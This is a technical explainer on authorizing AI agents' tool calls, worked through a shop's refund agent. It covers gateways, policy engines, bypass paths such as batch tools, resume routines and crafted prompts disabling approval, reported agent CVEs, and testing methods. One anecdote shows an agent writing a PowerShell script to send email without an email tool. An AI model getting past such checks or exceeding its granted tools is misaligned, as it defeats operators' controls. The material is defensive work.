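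The gateway also uses these rules to filter the tool list. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway leaves out any tool the rules would deny regardless of the arguments. Ana's list would therefore include `issue_refund`, because the rules allow some amounts, but omit `change_payout_account`.

Cedar's analysis can also show how a change to the rules would affect what they allow. In one of AWS's examples, a company blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then adds a condition so that the block applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This makes the policy looser, although the added condition looks like a tighter restriction, because an order for 73 items now qualifies for the discount. The analysis marks the new policy as "more permissive" before it takes effect. The same analysis would be hard to do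 for checks spread through ordinary program code.

A gateway may lack the data it needs to check a call. In another of AWS's examples, the gateway's rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the tool call's arguments. A model could supply a recent date for an old order, and the rule would allow the call. The refund service could read the real date from the order.

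AgentCore's gateway denies every call if its role lacks the permissions it needs to consult the policy engine. But an experimental AWS library for setting up gateways defaults to log-only mode when a developer attaches a policy engine, so the rules block nothing unless the developer changes that setting. According to AWS, individual policies have a separate setting that enforces them by default, which makes it easier to miss that the gateway is only logging. An attacker or careless administrator with access to the gateway's settings could also switch it to log-only mode, so the shop should restrict that access and send an alert whenever the mode changes.

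Gateways may differ in how they handle errors. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for one design, requires every component to deny a call if an error occurs. But *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026), a proposal from an independent author, notes that no specification defines how programs placed between MCP clients and servers must behave. A company that buys a gateway should test what the gateway does when its policy service is unavailable.

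### A standard way to ask for a decision

AuthZEN is a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. Its Authorization API, final since January 2026, standardises the message that an enforcement point sends to a decision point. The message describes a subject, an action, a resource and the context, and the decision point returns true or false.

Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, adapt this to MCP tools. Their draft, known as COAZ, lets a server state in a tool's schema which parts of the token and the call belong in each field. In the February draft's syntax, the shop could describe `issue_refund` like this:

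```json
"x-coaz-mapping": {
  "subject":  [{ "type": "'user'", "id": "token.sub" }],
  "resource": [{ "type": "'order'", "id": "params.arguments.order_id" }],
  "context":  [{ "agent": "token.client_id",
                 "amount": "params.arguments.amount" }]
}
```

When Ana tries to refund $80 on order 2077, the enforcement point fills in the values and sends this question to the decision point:

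```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "ana" },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "2077" },
  "context":  { "agent": "support-agent", "amount": 80 }
}
```

The enforcement point can be a gateway or the server itself. It must validate the token first, then refuse the call if the decision point returns false or can't be reached, or if a value is missing. Some calls need more than one permission. To copy a file, for example, the user needs permission to read the original and to write to the destination, so the enforcement point must refuse the call unless both checks return true.

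The standard doesn't provide the decision point with the owner of order 2077, so the shop still has to give it access to that information or check ownership elsewhere. A gateway also depends on the server's description. The draft advises gateways to check that a mapping is well formed, but a well-formed mapping could leave out the amount, and then no rule could limit the amount.

Another weakness of the February draft is that it doesn't guarantee an AuthZEN check on every tool call. A tool gets a check only if its developer marks it as compatible and some enforcement point on the route reads the mapping. Otherwise, the draft warns, the call depends on whatever other controls exist, such as scopes.

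Newer drafts deal with part of this. In June, the working group adopted the profile as an official draft (OpenID Foundation, 2026). On July 31, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) introduced a general framework and a separate document for MCP that gives every MCP method a default mapping. An enforcement point can then request a decision about a tool even if its developer wrote no mapping. But a default can't capture what each tool's arguments mean, so the shop would still want its own mapping for refunds. Both documents are early drafts and may change.

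### One gateway or a check in every service?

AWS argues for putting authorization in one place outside both the agent and the tools. It accepts that checks in program code are more robust than instructions to a model, but considers them hard to audit when scattered across many services. Uppala similarly argues for a single policy file that people can review and test. Baran adds that a new agent behind a gateway gets the existing rules without new authorization code.

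Evidence from MCP servers partly supports this view. In the largest group of insecure servers that Huang and colleagues found, developers had written a check, but it covered only some cases or relied on memory shared between calls. A company that writes a separate check for each of fifty services will probably get some of them wrong.

The Coalition for Secure AI instead requires authorization at each step of a request and again at the final tool, API or data system, because an initial gateway alone still allows confused-deputy problems. Cerbos' *Per-hop PBAC* argues that each service has information that earlier ones lacked. For instance, the agent may lack information about which records a tool will read, and the tool may lack the exact query the database will run. A gateway also can't stop requests that bypass it, as Baran points out despite otherwise favouring gateways.

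The February AuthZEN draft describes checks at both the gateway and the server as possible but "redundant". They are redundant if both send the same authorization request to the same decision point and every tool call passes through the gateway. They are not redundant for order 2077, because the refund service can look up the order's owner and the gateway can't.

AWS and the Coalition argue from design principles and don't report how often either arrangement fails. AWS also sells a gateway, and Cerbos sells a decision engine that gateways and services can both use. Still, a check in the service seems better supported for any action that moves money or exposes private data, because a gateway can't check calls it never receives or apply rules that depend on information it lacks.

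The shop can still keep its rules central by putting its policy in one decision point that both the gateway and the refund service consult. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a layered design on Amazon's gateway. The gateway checks the tool call and issues a token limited to one tenant. The MCP server uses that token to query the data, and the data service restricts the rows and columns that each user can read.

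More checks create more ways to block legitimate work. If every service consults one decision point and denies requests when it gets no answer, an outage there stops every refund. For high-capability agents, the Coalition therefore requires a plan for such failures, such as handing the work to a person or halting the agent. Rules kept apart from a tool can also go out of date. In Baran's example, a developer renames an argument that a gateway rule depends on. A carefully written rule denies calls that lack the expected argument, which is safe but causes an outage, while a carelessly written one lets them through.

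At the shop, the gateway could decide who may use each tool, and the refund service could check the amount, the order's owner and earlier refunds. The shop should store Ana's $100 limit in only one place, even if both programs enforce it. If it kept two copies and raised the limit to $150 only at the gateway, the gateway would approve her $120 refund and the refund service would reject it.

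## How does a second execution path defeat a correct check?

Suppose the shop runs its support agent and the three tools in one program on its own server. The developer has written a correct `decide` function, which applies Ana's limit, looks up who owns the order and denies the call if anything is missing. Later the developer adds a batch tool, which lets the model send several calls at once, and a resume routine, which runs calls that had to wait for Ben's approval.

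```python
def normal_turn(caller, call):
    if decide(caller, call) != "allow":
        return refuse(call)
    return TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)

def batch(calls):            # a fourth tool, which all staff may use
    return [TOOLS[c.name](**c.args) for c in calls]

def resume(saved_call):      # runs after somebody clicks "approve"
    return TOOLS[saved_call.name](**saved_call.args)
```

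The `TOOLS` table maps each tool's name to its function. The normal turn calls `decide` before it runs the function. The other two routines look up the function and run it without calling `decide`.

The developer tests the three original tools as Ana. She can read order 1042 and refund $40 on it. The program refuses her $800 refund, a refund on the other shop's order 2077, and a change to the payout account. Every test passes, but the $800 refund still goes through if the model puts it inside a batch. `decide` checks only the call to `batch`, which it allows because a batch does nothing by itself. The resume routine runs whatever call the program saved, without checking who approved it, whether Ana still works at the shop, or whether somebody has refunded the order in the meantime. Neither the batch routine nor the resume routine receives the caller's identity, so neither could apply her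 limit.

Nothing in `decide` is wrong, and more tests through the normal turn would not reveal the problem.

### The check has to be on every path

It isn't enough for every path to contain some call to `decide`. The path through the batch tool does contain one, but it concerns the batch and not the refund inside it. The condition has to mention the particular call:

```
for every path that ends in tool(caller, arguments):
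    decide(caller, tool, arguments) = allow
    must come earlier on that path, and nothing may change in between
```

This is complete mediation, applied to a program with several routes to the same function. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. It defines the agent broadly, as the model, the code that drives the model, and any process that either starts. That breadth matters here because the shop's two open routes are in the developer's code, and even a perfectly behaved model could trigger them by accident.

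Research on defences for agents often assumes this condition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves security guarantees for systems in which the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor, which decides one request at a time. A program that runs calls in parallel must still present them to the monitor in some order. A harness that checks and executes every call itself meets this assumption, but an agent with an unmonitored browser does not, so the proofs don't apply to it.

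Designers can easily overestimate how much a check covers. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system whose kernel, the most privileged part, checks agents' tool calls. An early version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the check. Son later rebuilt the list, found 59 paths, and withdrew the claim. The check covered 43 of them, and ten others touched nothing that needed a check. The remaining six could reach protected resources, for example to send messages, without being checked. Son had designed the system around complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked, and still found these gaps only by listing the paths one by one.

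### Another way into the loop

A harness alternates between the model and its tools in a loop. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore offers this loop as a managed service, which a customer's program starts by sending messages. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the loop could run a tool call from the caller's most recent message without invoking the model, and it didn't check where the call had come from. The caller had to be logged in and could reach only the tools the operator had configured.

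AWS now rejects a request before it reaches the loop if the final message contains a tool call written by the caller. The rule covers only the final message, presumably because earlier messages can legitimately record calls the model made. AWS made the change on its own servers by July 31, so customers had nothing to install.

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi reported the flaw and presented their research, called CoreBreak, at the Black Hat USA security conference in August. They also found related flaws in agent software from Google and Vercel. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* reports four flaws in all and no public record of anyone using them in an attack. Ingber and Ivgi distinguish these flaws from prompt injection because the model never takes part, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade it.

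The damage this kind of flaw can do depends on what the operator expected the model to prevent. An operator who had put the $100 limit in the prompt would have lost it, but a limit in the refund function would still have applied.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, has a second execution path by design. Its central program, the Gateway, has a web endpoint called `/tools/invoke` that runs a single tool directly. The developers intended it for a limited set of tools. But before version 2026.2.14, according to GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026), the endpoint did not by default block the tools that start other agent sessions or send messages into them. Someone with the Gateway's credential could therefore use it to control whole agents. Some clients could also approve risky requests with too little user involvement, which made the problem worse. GitLab rates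 the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

The developers responded by denying high-risk tools on this route unless the operator allows them. Client programs now ask the user about every request that goes beyond reading or searching, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25115 · Npm · Openclaw*.

Today the endpoint applies the same chain of tool policies as the agent's normal route and blocks twelve further tools by default, including those that run shell commands. According to OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API*, it still differs from that route in two ways. It adds no approval prompt for individual calls, and it gives anyone with the shared token or password the operator's full rights, even if the request asks for fewer. OpenClaw's developers therefore advise against exposing it to the public internet and recommend separate Gateways for people who don't trust each other. That is reasonable for software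 that mostly serves one owner, but if Ana and Ben shared a Gateway and its password, the endpoint couldn't tell them apart.

Other paths to OpenClaw's tools also bypassed checks. Operators can attach hooks, functions that run before each tool call and can audit or block it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) describes an internal MCP connection that let a caller who wasn't the owner skip both these hooks and the rules that reserve some tools for the owner. Corgea's *OpenClaw* reports that commands from skills, which are add-ons for the agent, could also skip the hooks.

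SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53814* describes a third gap, in which an outside program with a limited token could start an agent run and the Gateway gave that run the owner's token. Any later check would have treated the run's calls as the owner's and allowed them. The condition above includes the caller because a path can go through the check and still allow unauthorized calls if they carry someone else's authority.

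### A tool that runs other tools

Strands Agents, AWS's toolkit, has a tool similar to the shop's batch tool. It is called `batch` and runs several tools in a single call. Another ready-made tool, `python_repl`, asks the operator for approval before running Python code on the agent's machine. According to AWS's advisory on CVE-2026-78379, a crafted prompt could use `batch` to send `python_repl` a setting that turned off the approval step.

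The bypass worked only if the same agent had both tools, so AWS advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to remove one of them. A developer who reviewed each tool separately could have concluded that both were safe, because `python_repl` prompted for approval and `batch` had no dangerous effect of its own.

Unlike the shop's batch tool, which goes around the check, the Strands batch tool called `python_repl` with its approval step in place but passed an argument that disabled it. Moving a check into the tool function therefore doesn't help if the function also accepts an argument that skips the check. AWS had fixed a similar flag in its shell tool (CVE-2026-18733) only weeks earlier.

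In version 0.8.5, `python_repl` reads this setting only from an environment variable, which the operator sets when starting the program. No tool call can change it, whichever route the call takes.

### Tools that arrive after the filter

A check can also run too early. OpenClaw lets operators restrict an agent's tools with profiles, allow and deny lists, and special rules for sandboxes and for subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task. The program applied these policies to its core tools before it added tools from bundled MCP and LSP sources. (LSP, the Language Server Protocol, is a standard way for editors to get information about code.) A bundled tool could therefore remain available when the operator's policy should have removed it (GitLab, *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4*, 2026).

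In simplified code, the repair is small:

```python
# Before: the bundled tools never meet the policy
tools = apply_policy(core_tools) + bundled_tools

# After: both groups do
tools = apply_policy(core_tools) + apply_policy(bundled_tools)
```

The real fix came in version 2026.4.20. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37328 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), the final policy pass applies about seven kinds of rule to both normal runs and compaction, the step in which an agent condenses a long conversation to make room. Compaction sets up its own use of the tools, so fixing only normal runs would have left another gap.

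GitLab rates this flaw as medium severity. It affected only operators who had set up a bundled source and written a policy that should have restricted it, and it gave no access to outsiders without an account. An operator could still have tested the policy on every core tool and found that it worked. A check on each call would have refused the bundled tool too, because such a check doesn't depend on when the tool was added to the list.

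### Approvals that stop only one branch

Pausing for a person's approval creates further paths, because other work may continue during the pause. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six open-source frameworks with small programs that used no model. Five of the frameworks let a developer require approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the approval request paused only its own branch. An action running in parallel in the same step finished during the pause, so a rejection came too late to stop that action. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run.

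At the shop, the model might write calls for an $800 refund and a $90 refund in one turn. Ana is allowed to make the smaller refund herself, so only the larger one waits for Ben's approval. Ben sees that a customer's message has misled the agent and clicks "reject", but the $90 refund has already gone through.

Khan then connected live models to LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect while the run was waiting for a decision. This happened every time the model requested the action together with a harmless lookup. But Khan's test program placed the action alongside the approval instead of after it, which made the leak inevitable whenever the model requested that combination. In a different test, with 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 actions that LangGraph scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, and none of the 363 that came after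 the approval did. The action therefore waits as expected if the developer puts the approval directly before it.

It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, two models produced 71 batches that included an action requiring approval, and none of those batches contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. Khan also collected thirteen public reports of related failures. Some users saw actions repeat or continue after cancellation, but nobody reported an action that ran while a person was deciding whether to approve it.

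Resuming a paused step can repeat its actions. LangGraph restarts the step from the beginning, so anything the step did before it asked for approval happens again. If the step refunded $40 and then asked Ben about something else, his approval would trigger a second $40 refund. `decide` might allow both because each is within Ana's limit, so the refund function would have to detect the repeat from an idempotency key or the order's earlier refunds. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK keep completed work when they resume and did not repeat the action.

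### A different means to the same effect

Every path so far has ended in one of the program's own tool functions, so a developer could find the paths by searching for all calls to them. An agent may also be able to produce the same effect without using those functions.

*Your Agent Has a Side Door* (Greenberg, 2026) retells a story from Michael Forrester of Accenture. An employee wanted an agent to send email, but the company hadn't given it an email tool. The agent wrote a script for PowerShell, a Windows command shell, and sent the message through Outlook with the employee's access. Forrester didn't consider this a security violation, because the agent used only capabilities already on an approved machine. This is a single anecdote, and the employee did want the email sent. But if the company withheld the tool to stop agents from sending email, the restriction didn't work.

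*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) calls two actions "effect-equivalent" if they have the same effects on the outside world, whatever their names and arguments. An email, a web request, a browser session, a shell command and a message to another agent can all carry the same customer list out of a company. Complete mediation has to cover all of them, but a rule about a tool called `send_email` covers only one.

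Greenberg recommends starting from the action instead of the tool list. The developer writes down every route by which the agent could perform the action, and for each route notes whose identity the receiving service sees. For the shop's refunds, the list might look like this:

| Route to a refund | Identity the payment provider sees | What limits the refund |
|---|---|---|
| The `issue_refund` tool | The shop | The shop's own check |
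| A shell script that uses a copy of the payment key | The shop | Only the provider's general limits |
| A browser in which Ben is signed in to the provider's website | Ben | Whatever Ben's account there may do |

The shop can close the middle route by keeping the key only in the refund service. The browser route is harder to close because it doesn't require a secret that the agent shouldn't have. The provider sees Ben's valid session and can't tell whether Ben or the agent clicked the button.

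For email, Greenberg proposes having the mail service refuse the request. The shop could similarly limit Ben's account on the provider's website so that large refunds are possible only through the refund service. If Ben needs to issue large refunds on the website for his own work, the shop has to keep the agent out of his signed-in browser.

Some researchers place the check below all the tools, where the different execution paths converge. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, so it covers a script the agent has just written as well as a ready-made tool. *Kairos* (2026) monitors everything that enters or leaves the agent's machine and can hold back an effect while the agent continues provisionally.

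A check at this level covers more routes, but a system call may show a connection to the payment provider but not the $800 refund it carries. *AgentBouncer* compensates by having a language model judge whether an unfamiliar request is necessary and safe, then reusing the answer for the rest of the run. That may stop a script from reading files it doesn't need, but it can't replace a fixed limit on refunds. *Kairos* holds effects back partly because a monitor often can't tell where data came from or what the user intended, and would otherwise have to block legitimate work or let attacks through.

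### Why the extra paths appear

Developers rarely set out to bypass a check. They usually add a feature, and the feature needs to run tools.

| Feature | What it adds | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming | Code that handles the model's reply piece by piece, often separate from the code that waits for the whole reply | The check, or the last part of the arguments it should examine |
| Retries | A queue that stores failed calls and runs them later | A new decision based on the caller's current permissions |
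| Sub-agents | A second agent with a loop of its own | The first agent's rules, or the identity of the user it serves |
| Plug-ins | Tools that join after the program has started | The rules that the program applied at startup |
| Compatibility endpoints | An entry that accepts requests in another product's format | Checks that sit before the point where the program translates the request |

The new code has to call the tool function, but it works without calling `decide`. Omitting that call may even make the code simpler, because the developer doesn't have to identify the caller and pass that information along. A reviewer sees a new batch tool and no edits to any security code, and all the existing tests still pass.

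A bypass can also depend on a combination of features. The Strands bypass needed two tools, and OpenClaw's bundled tools became a problem only with a restrictive policy. Each new feature can interact with all the earlier ones, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features.

### Three kinds of repair

AWS repaired the AgentCore loop by rejecting the input. This kind of fix is quick to make and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, which suits a service where every customer is exposed until the fix arrives. But it blocks only one route and depends on recognising every dangerous form of input. OpenClaw had a similar problem elsewhere with a handwritten list of settings that the model must not change, because developers added sensitive settings without adding them to the list. According to OSV, a model under an attacker's influence could then change settings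 for command execution and credential forwarding. A list of the settings that the model may change would have blocked changes to the new settings by default.

The `python_repl` fix stopped callers from setting a parameter. This is stronger because it covers every route to the tool, including routes nobody has found yet. The operator loses some flexibility, since the setting now applies to the whole process instead of a single call. The fix also works only if the check is already inside the tool. Removing a parameter from the shop's batch tool would achieve nothing, because that route has no check.

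The third repair moves the check to a point where the paths meet. In the shop's program, one function can become the only code that runs tools:

```python
def run_tool(caller, call, approval=None):
    if decide(caller, call, approval) != "allow":
        return refuse(call)
    return TOOLS[call.name](caller, **call.args)

def normal_turn(caller, call):
    return run_tool(caller, call)

def batch(caller, calls):
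    return [run_tool(caller, c) for c in calls]

def resume(saved):
    caller = current_user(saved.user_id)   # today's permissions
    return run_tool(caller, saved.call, saved.approval)
```

The batch tool now gets a decision on each refund in the batch. The resume routine looks up Ana's current permissions and passes Ben's approval to `decide`, which must confirm that the approval came from Ben and covers this exact call. The change takes more work than the other repairs because every route now has to pass along the caller's identity.

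OpenClaw made a similar change in version 2026.2.19. Its owner-only rule had depended on tool names and worked inconsistently across routes. According to OSV, the developers moved the rule into shared code, removed the separate copies from individual tools, and added tests to catch unclassified Gateway methods. But the internal MCP connection could still skip the rule until version 2026.4.24. Shared code protects only the routes that call it, and developers can still add routes that don't call it.

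The shop can make that mistake harder if its refund function requires proof of an authorization decision. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), the check issues a lease for one exact action, and the tool runs only with that lease. Zheng and Yang use a single-use permit in much the same way. In their tests, which included attempts to reach an effect by an alternate path, none of 2,560 simulated attacks caused a harmful effect, while the best of their incomplete designs let 65.6% through. The tests measure whether the program follows its own rules, so they don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. The complete design added a median of about seven milliseconds per action.

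A permit can't prevent a refund if another program can issue it without calling the function that requires the permit. Khan's SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each action before it happens, has the same limit when developers connect tools to it one by one, because any tool they forget to connect runs without approval. Khan therefore also used the operating system to restrict the tools' network access so that they could connect only to SoundGate. If a developer then forgets to connect a new tool that sends money over the network, the tool can't reach the payment provider, and the developer finds out the first time it runs. This restriction doesn't cover files or memory that programs share, which need further restrictions.

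## How can you test that every tool is protected on every path?

To find faults like those in the shop's batch and resume routines, a developer has to send forbidden calls through every route to every tool. The developer first needs to know which tools and routes exist.

### 1. Take the list of tools from the running program

A list that somebody keeps by hand goes out of date, and it leaves out tools that plug-ins add at startup. The test should instead start the program with its production settings, read the registry (the table in which the program looks up tool names) and compare it with the policy:

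```python
def test_every_tool_has_a_policy():
    tools = set(start_program().registry)
    assert len(tools) >= 4            # an empty list must not pass
    assert tools == set(policy.tools)
```

If the two lists differ, the test fails and stops the build, the automatic process that prepares a release. This catches tools without a policy, which are the more obvious danger, and policies without a tool. A leftover policy is a risk because somebody may later give a new tool the old name, and with it the old permissions.

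The line about the empty list guards against a mistake. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports the same mistake in the authors' own software, which controls an agent's calls to outside suppliers. The software accepted a change of supplier if every test case gave the expected result, so it also accepted a change when there were no test cases. Without the line about the empty list, the shop's tests would also pass if the registry failed to load.

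This test shows only that each tool has some policy. The shop's `batch` tool had a policy and still let the $800 refund through.

### 2. List every route to each tool

Searching the shop's code for `issue_refund` won't reveal the routes, because all three routines fetch the function from the `TOOLS` table. The developer also has to search for uses of the table. The list should also include every web endpoint, message queue and scheduled job that can start a tool call, and every program that holds the payment key.

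Some paths don't look like tool calls. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, including background processes that outlive the call that started them, tasks handed to a scheduler, sub-agents, and requests that a tool server sends back into the harness. Five of the 15 bypass every common arrangement of controls except one in the operating system's kernel.

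Checking every item on such a list can't reveal a route missing from it. *AID-Guard* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions, accounts for all 39 items in its inventory, of which 20 passed and 19 didn't apply. But it doesn't intercept a route that somebody forgot to declare.

The developer needs to monitor the program from outside to find missing checks. Toyoda and colleagues recorded the agent's actions with a sensor in the kernel and matched them against the decisions that the controls had logged. In one arrangement, the harness's permission checks and a gateway together covered every tool call. Eight other actions, which included writing files, starting processes and opening network connections directly, took effect without any decision from those controls.

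More simply, the shop can compare the payment provider's list of refunds with its own log of "allow" decisions every night. A refund with no matching decision came by an unlisted route.

### 3. Send forbidden calls without the model

If you type "refund $800" to the agent as Ana and no money moves, that doesn't show that the check works, because the model may have declined to make the call.

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a study of controls for MCP-style agents, Liu (2026) planted hostile text in the material that GPT-6.1 Sol read during its tasks. The text reached the model in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's action. Liu therefore treats the controls' blocking rate for this model as undefined, even though no attack succeeded. Leong describes a similar gap in tests of the deletion gate. Of 473 attacks, 440 never reached the gate, so only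 33 tested it.

The test should write the tool call itself. On the normal route, it passes the harness a finished call in place of the model's reply. On the batch route, it puts the forbidden call inside a batch, and on the resume route, in the store of saved calls. For a server on a network, it sends `tools/call` with Ana's token. Each test has to begin at the start of its route, because a test that calls `decide` directly would pass even if no route called it.

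A test can also mistake a slow start for a bypass if it runs before the check has started. Toyoda and colleagues avoid this by first sending one call that the policy must deny. They start measuring only after the check has refused that call and logged the refusal.

### 4. Judge by what changed

An error message is weak evidence that nothing happened. A refund function can send the money and then crash while formatting the reply. In 150 of Waghmare and Sufi's test runs, a simulated supplier carried out an action but its reply was lost or unusable. When a program responded by trying the next supplier, the action was carried out twice every time. The duplicates were easy to count because a separate ledger recorded each effect, whatever the program reported.

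The shop's tests can replace the payment provider with a stand-in that records refunds, and check that record after each call. They should run any pending jobs before checking it, since a failed refund may be waiting in a retry queue. Reading an order changes nothing, so to test `read_order` they can put a random string in order 1042 and look for it in everything the caller receives.

Liu counts a timeout, crash or failed setup as inconclusive, never as a blocked attack. Without that rule, a test server that was switched off would appear to block every attack.

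The backend's state can also reveal a check that makes the wrong decision and logs it as correct. In some of Leong's trials, the agent was allowed to delete files in a folder that contained a symbolic link, which pointed to another location. The models tried 34 times to delete through the link. A check that followed the link denied every attempt. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed them all, because every path began with the permitted folder. Its log would have shown nothing unusual, but comparing lists of files from before and after would have revealed deletions outside the folder.

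A fault may not change any decision until the rules change. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, Shaw's own system, which applies one policy at four places: in the agent's code, at an MCP gateway, at a network proxy, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Shaw deliberately made the last three lose a call's arguments on the way to the decision point. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, because no rule in use depended on the missing argument, and only comparing the original call with the request that reached the decision point revealed the loss. The shop's tests should therefore record that request too, or a route that drops the amount will go unnoticed until somebody adds a limit on it.

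### 5. Include calls that must succeed

A server that refuses everything would pass every test so far. *Day 11｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (大魔術熊貓工程師, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial on expense approvals, addresses this with three test cases. In the first, a manager asks to approve another company's expense, and a vulnerable version of the program approves it. In the second, the repaired version receives the identical request, refuses it, and leaves the ledger unchanged. In the third, the manager asks to approve an expense from their own company, and the repaired version must approve it.

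The vulnerable version trusts an identity in the request and skips the policy, while the repaired version does neither. Comparing them shows that the whole repair works, but not which of the two changes was needed.

If a system refuses too many requests, some attacks may be impossible to test. One of Liu's configurations declined every request for approval. It completed only 14 of 25 legitimate tasks, and 3 of 18 attacks still succeeded. Another attack, which replays an approved action, could not be tested because the configuration never approved the original action.

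### 6. Remove the check and run the tests again

The tests themselves may be faulty, even if they pass. Mutation testing can reveal this. The developer makes a small damaging change to a copy of the program and checks whether any test fails. If none does, the change is said to survive. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) applies this method to tests for agent infrastructure and traces each surviving change to find where its effect stops. The tests may never run the changed line, they may run it only with values for which the change makes no difference, or they may not check anything the wrong result affects.

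In the shop's repaired program, every route goes through `run_tool`. If the developer replaces its call to `decide` with a line that allows every call, forbidden calls should succeed on all three routes and the tests for all three should fail. If only the tests of the normal turn fail, the other tests aren't reaching the tools. The developer can then restore the check, bring back only the old batch routine, and confirm that a batch test fails.

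This should happen in a disposable copy of the source code, as in Liu's experiments. A setting that switches off the check for testing would be one more setting for an attacker to find, like the one that let calls skip approval in Strands' `python_repl`.

Liu removed 16 checks one at a time and ran 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks after each removal. In seven cases, no additional attack succeeded. Targeted tests showed that six of those seven removals mattered, while the seventh affected only the audit records. One of the six made the server trust the caller's description of a resource over the resource it would open, which the 18 attacks missed because none supplied a false description. In other systems, a later check may stop the same attack, so a removal that goes undetected doesn't always mean that the tests are poor.

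Who chooses the changes can affect how many the tests detect. Waghmare and Sufi chose and disabled five safety mechanisms, including the denial of unauthorized calls, and their 43 tests detected all five changes. Shaw automatically generated 149 small changes to the code that passes calls to the decision point, and the tests missed 73. Some of those were harmless, but others exposed gaps. For example, the tests didn't detect that two of the routes dropped the field that records on whose authority a call was made.

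### The support agent's 27 cells

The shop has three tools, three callers and three routes, which makes 27 combinations. A short program can test them all:

```python
for caller in [ana, ben, third_caller]:
    for call in [READ_1042, REFUND_40, CHANGE_ACCOUNT]:
        for send in [normal_turn, inside_batch, after_resume]:
            shop = fresh_test_shop()
            send(shop, caller, call)
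            shop.run_pending_jobs()
            assert shop.took_effect(call) == ((caller, call) in PERMITTED)
```

The developer writes `PERMITTED` by hand from the shop's rules, because if the test got its expected answers from `decide`, a wrong rule there would make the expected answer wrong too, and the test would still pass. The saved calls in the resume tests have no approval from Ben, so the right answer is the same on every route.

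The developer's original program, before the repair, would give these results, with the wrong ones in bold:

| Caller and tool | Should it run? | Normal turn | Inside a batch | After a resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, `read_order` | Yes | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Ana, `issue_refund` for $40 | Yes | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Ana, `change_payout_account` | No | Refused | **Runs** | **Runs** |
| Ben, `read_order` | Yes | Runs | Runs | Runs |
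| Ben, `issue_refund` for $40 | Yes | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Ben, `change_payout_account` | Yes | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Third caller, `read_order` | No | Refused | Refused | **Runs** |
| Third caller, `issue_refund` for $40 | No | Refused | Refused | **Runs** |
| Third caller, `change_payout_account` | No | Refused | Refused | **Runs** |

Tests through the normal turn cover nine cells, and all nine are correct. The five wrong results are among the other 18. The batch route has only one wrong cell, because the program lets only staff use `batch`. A developer who tested that route as the third caller, the most obvious attacker, would have been refused access.

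The resume results assume that a call from the third caller could get into the store of saved calls. That may be hard today, but the case is still worth testing because the resume routine shouldn't depend on every other part of the program to keep bad calls out of the store.

### When the matrix grows

All 27 cells use a $40 refund on the shop's own order, so they can't test Ana's limit or order ownership. If the developer fixed the batch routine by checking only tool names, every cell would pass, but Ana could still refund $800.

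For `issue_refund`, the developer might try six amounts: $40, exactly $100, $100.01, a negative number, NaN and a word. Trying each amount with three orders (the shop's own order 1042, order 2077 from another shop, and an order that doesn't exist) makes 18 combinations. `read_order` needs the same three orders, and `change_payout_account` needs one approved account and one unknown account, which brings the total to 23 sets of arguments. Testing each set with three callers on three routes makes 207 cells, and a test of one route covers 69 of them.

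The shop can run all 207 cells. The slowest of Shaw's four routes took a median of 91.8 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, and at that speed the whole matrix would take about 19 seconds. A server with 200 tools, eight sets of arguments for each, three kinds of caller and six routes has 28,800 cells. Those would take about 44 minutes, which is acceptable for an overnight run but too slow after every small change.

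If all routes meet in one function, the developer can test the arguments thoroughly on one route and test the others mainly to confirm that they reach that function. At the shop, the developer runs all 69 cells through the normal turn. Each of the other two routes gets its nine basic cells plus Ana's $800 refund and her $80 refund on order 2077. This reduces the total from 207 cells to 91.

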